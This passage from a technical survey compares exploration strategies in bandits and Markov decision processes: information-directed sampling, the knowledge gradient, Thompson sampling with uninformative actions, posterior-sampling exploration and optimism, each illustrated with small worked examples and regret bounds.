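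With 100 doors, looking at the map has a loss of 1 and gives $\log100=4.6$ units of information, so its ratio is 0.22. Opening a door has an expected loss of 0.99 and gives 0.056 units, so its ratio is 17.5. The agent therefore looks at the map. It would also look at the map with four doors left, but with three it would open a door. This agrees with the comparison of averages above.

The ratio also leads to a regret bound. The expected loss on a step is $\sqrt{\Psi g}$, and the total information cannot exceed the initial entropy $E$ of the best action. If $\Psi$ never exceeds $\Gamma$, the expected losses over $T$ steps therefore add up to at most

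$$\sqrt{\Gamma E T}.$$

This limits only Bayesian regret.

The choice of information measure matters because an agent that tried to learn everything about $\theta$ could give up reward to learn facts that do not affect its decisions. Another method, the knowledge gradient, values an observation only by how much it improves the next decision. Suppose one action is known to give a reward of 1 half the time, and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 or 1/4, with a 20% chance that it is the better kind. A single success raises the second action's expected reward only to 0.46, which is still below 0.5, so it cannot change the decision. An agent using the knowledge gradient therefore never tries this action and loses an average of 0.05 per step forever. An agent using information-directed sampling does try it, because several observations together could show that it is better.

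Information-directed sampling doesn't account for how much time is left, so the agent would look at the map even on its last step, when the information is useless. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) studies a version for discounted rewards that becomes greedy when only immediate reward counts.

Computing the information can also be difficult. Russo and Van Roy prove that the best distribution never needs more than two actions, so an agent with few actions can check every pair, as in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026). With 100 doors and a map, there are 5,050 pairs. A planning problem has far too many policies to check every pair. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) instead adds an approximate measure of information to the reward of each state-action pair, like an exploration bonus, and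 proves a bound on regret averaged over the prior.

Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, adapted the method to reach the lower bound in linear bandits. Wagenmaker and Foster note that the extra terms in this case depend on the number of dimensions instead of the number of actions. In the simulations of the three-action example, this version performed about as well as the 2024 paper's own best algorithm.

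### When Thompson sampling can ignore uninformative actions

Some actions in a parameterized MDP give no information about the parameters. *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (Gimelfarb and Kim, 2023) gives the example of a server that the agent can open or close to new customers. At most one customer arrives per step, with unknown probability $\theta$. When the server is closed, the agent does not see whether anyone arrives.

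They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected posterior probability of the wrong parameters falls exponentially. The average regret per step then shrinks as $1/T$, so total regret stays bounded. In simulations with nine possible arrival rates and five million runs, the average regret fell at the predicted rate.

The main condition is that, in some state, the best action is informative for every candidate parameter. The agent must also return to that state often enough. The empty server is such a state. In the simulation, a customer pays 10 and costs only 0.5 on average to serve when nobody else is waiting, so the agent should open an empty server whatever the arrival rate. Doing so gives it the information it needs without giving up reward. The doors violate the condition because only the map distinguishes all the candidates, and it is never the best action. In Gopalan and Mannor's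 queue, the agent can learn about arrivals under either kind of service, so it does not need to give up reward to get information.

One way to seek information that requires giving up reward with Thompson sampling is to use the sampled model only to decide when to explore. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* does this for tabular MDPs that restart regularly. Before each episode, the agent compares the best policy for its estimates with the best policy for a sampled model. If the sampled model's policy is also optimal under the estimates, the agent exploits. Otherwise it follows a separate exploration policy $\pi_0$, which can include actions that are not optimal in any plausible model.

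If the optimal policy is unique and $\pi_0$ tries every state-action pair with positive probability, the regret after $K$ episodes is at most about $\log K$ times

$$\max_{M'}\ \frac{\text{reward that }\pi_0\text{ loses per episode}}{\text{divergence from }M'\text{ that }\pi_0\text{ collects per episode}},$$

where $M'$ ranges over the confusing models. With a well-chosen $\pi_0$, the method did much better than ordinary Thompson sampling in several difficult environments. But the user has to choose $\pi_0$, and the theorem does not show how to learn a good one. The proof also leaves a term that does not grow with $K$ but is exponential in the number of states.

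### The case for optimism

An optimistic agent needs only a valid confidence set and a way to plan, not a prior, a list of confusing models or a measure of information. It also has strong worst-case guarantees. For tabular MDPs that restart regularly, Chen and colleagues show that the regret bound of MVP, an algorithm that adds exploration bonuses, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The regret bound of FOCUS does the same for tabular MDPs without restarts. By contrast, finding a tractable algorithm with the best logarithmic regret is still an open problem, even for tabular MDPs with restarts, according to the 2026 paper on posterior sampling.

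But a worst-case guarantee depends on the family of models. The hardest tabular MDPs have no low-regret source of information, so an optimistic agent can be nearly optimal in the worst case over all tabular MDPs. If an agent knows that it faces the 100 doors and a genuine map, its worst-case regret is 1 if it looks at the map and 99 if it is optimistic. Ok and colleagues expected worst-case bounds to reveal little about the benefits of structure, because the hardest tabular MDPs also satisfy many structural assumptions.

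Foster and colleagues' decision-estimation coefficient, which *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) reviews, takes the family into account. For each way of choosing actions, it considers the model in the family with the largest value of

$$\text{expected loss}-\gamma\times\text{expected squared distance from the current estimate},$$

where the distance is between the predicted observations and $\gamma$ sets the value of information. The coefficient is the lowest value that the agent can guarantee by its choice of actions. Foster and colleagues use it to prove lower bounds on worst-case regret and nearly matching upper bounds. Their algorithm can choose an action that is not optimal in any plausible model if the information is worth the loss. The 2024 paper combines this approach with information-directed sampling and optimism, and its guarantees for contextual bandits do not require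 the true model to come from a prior.
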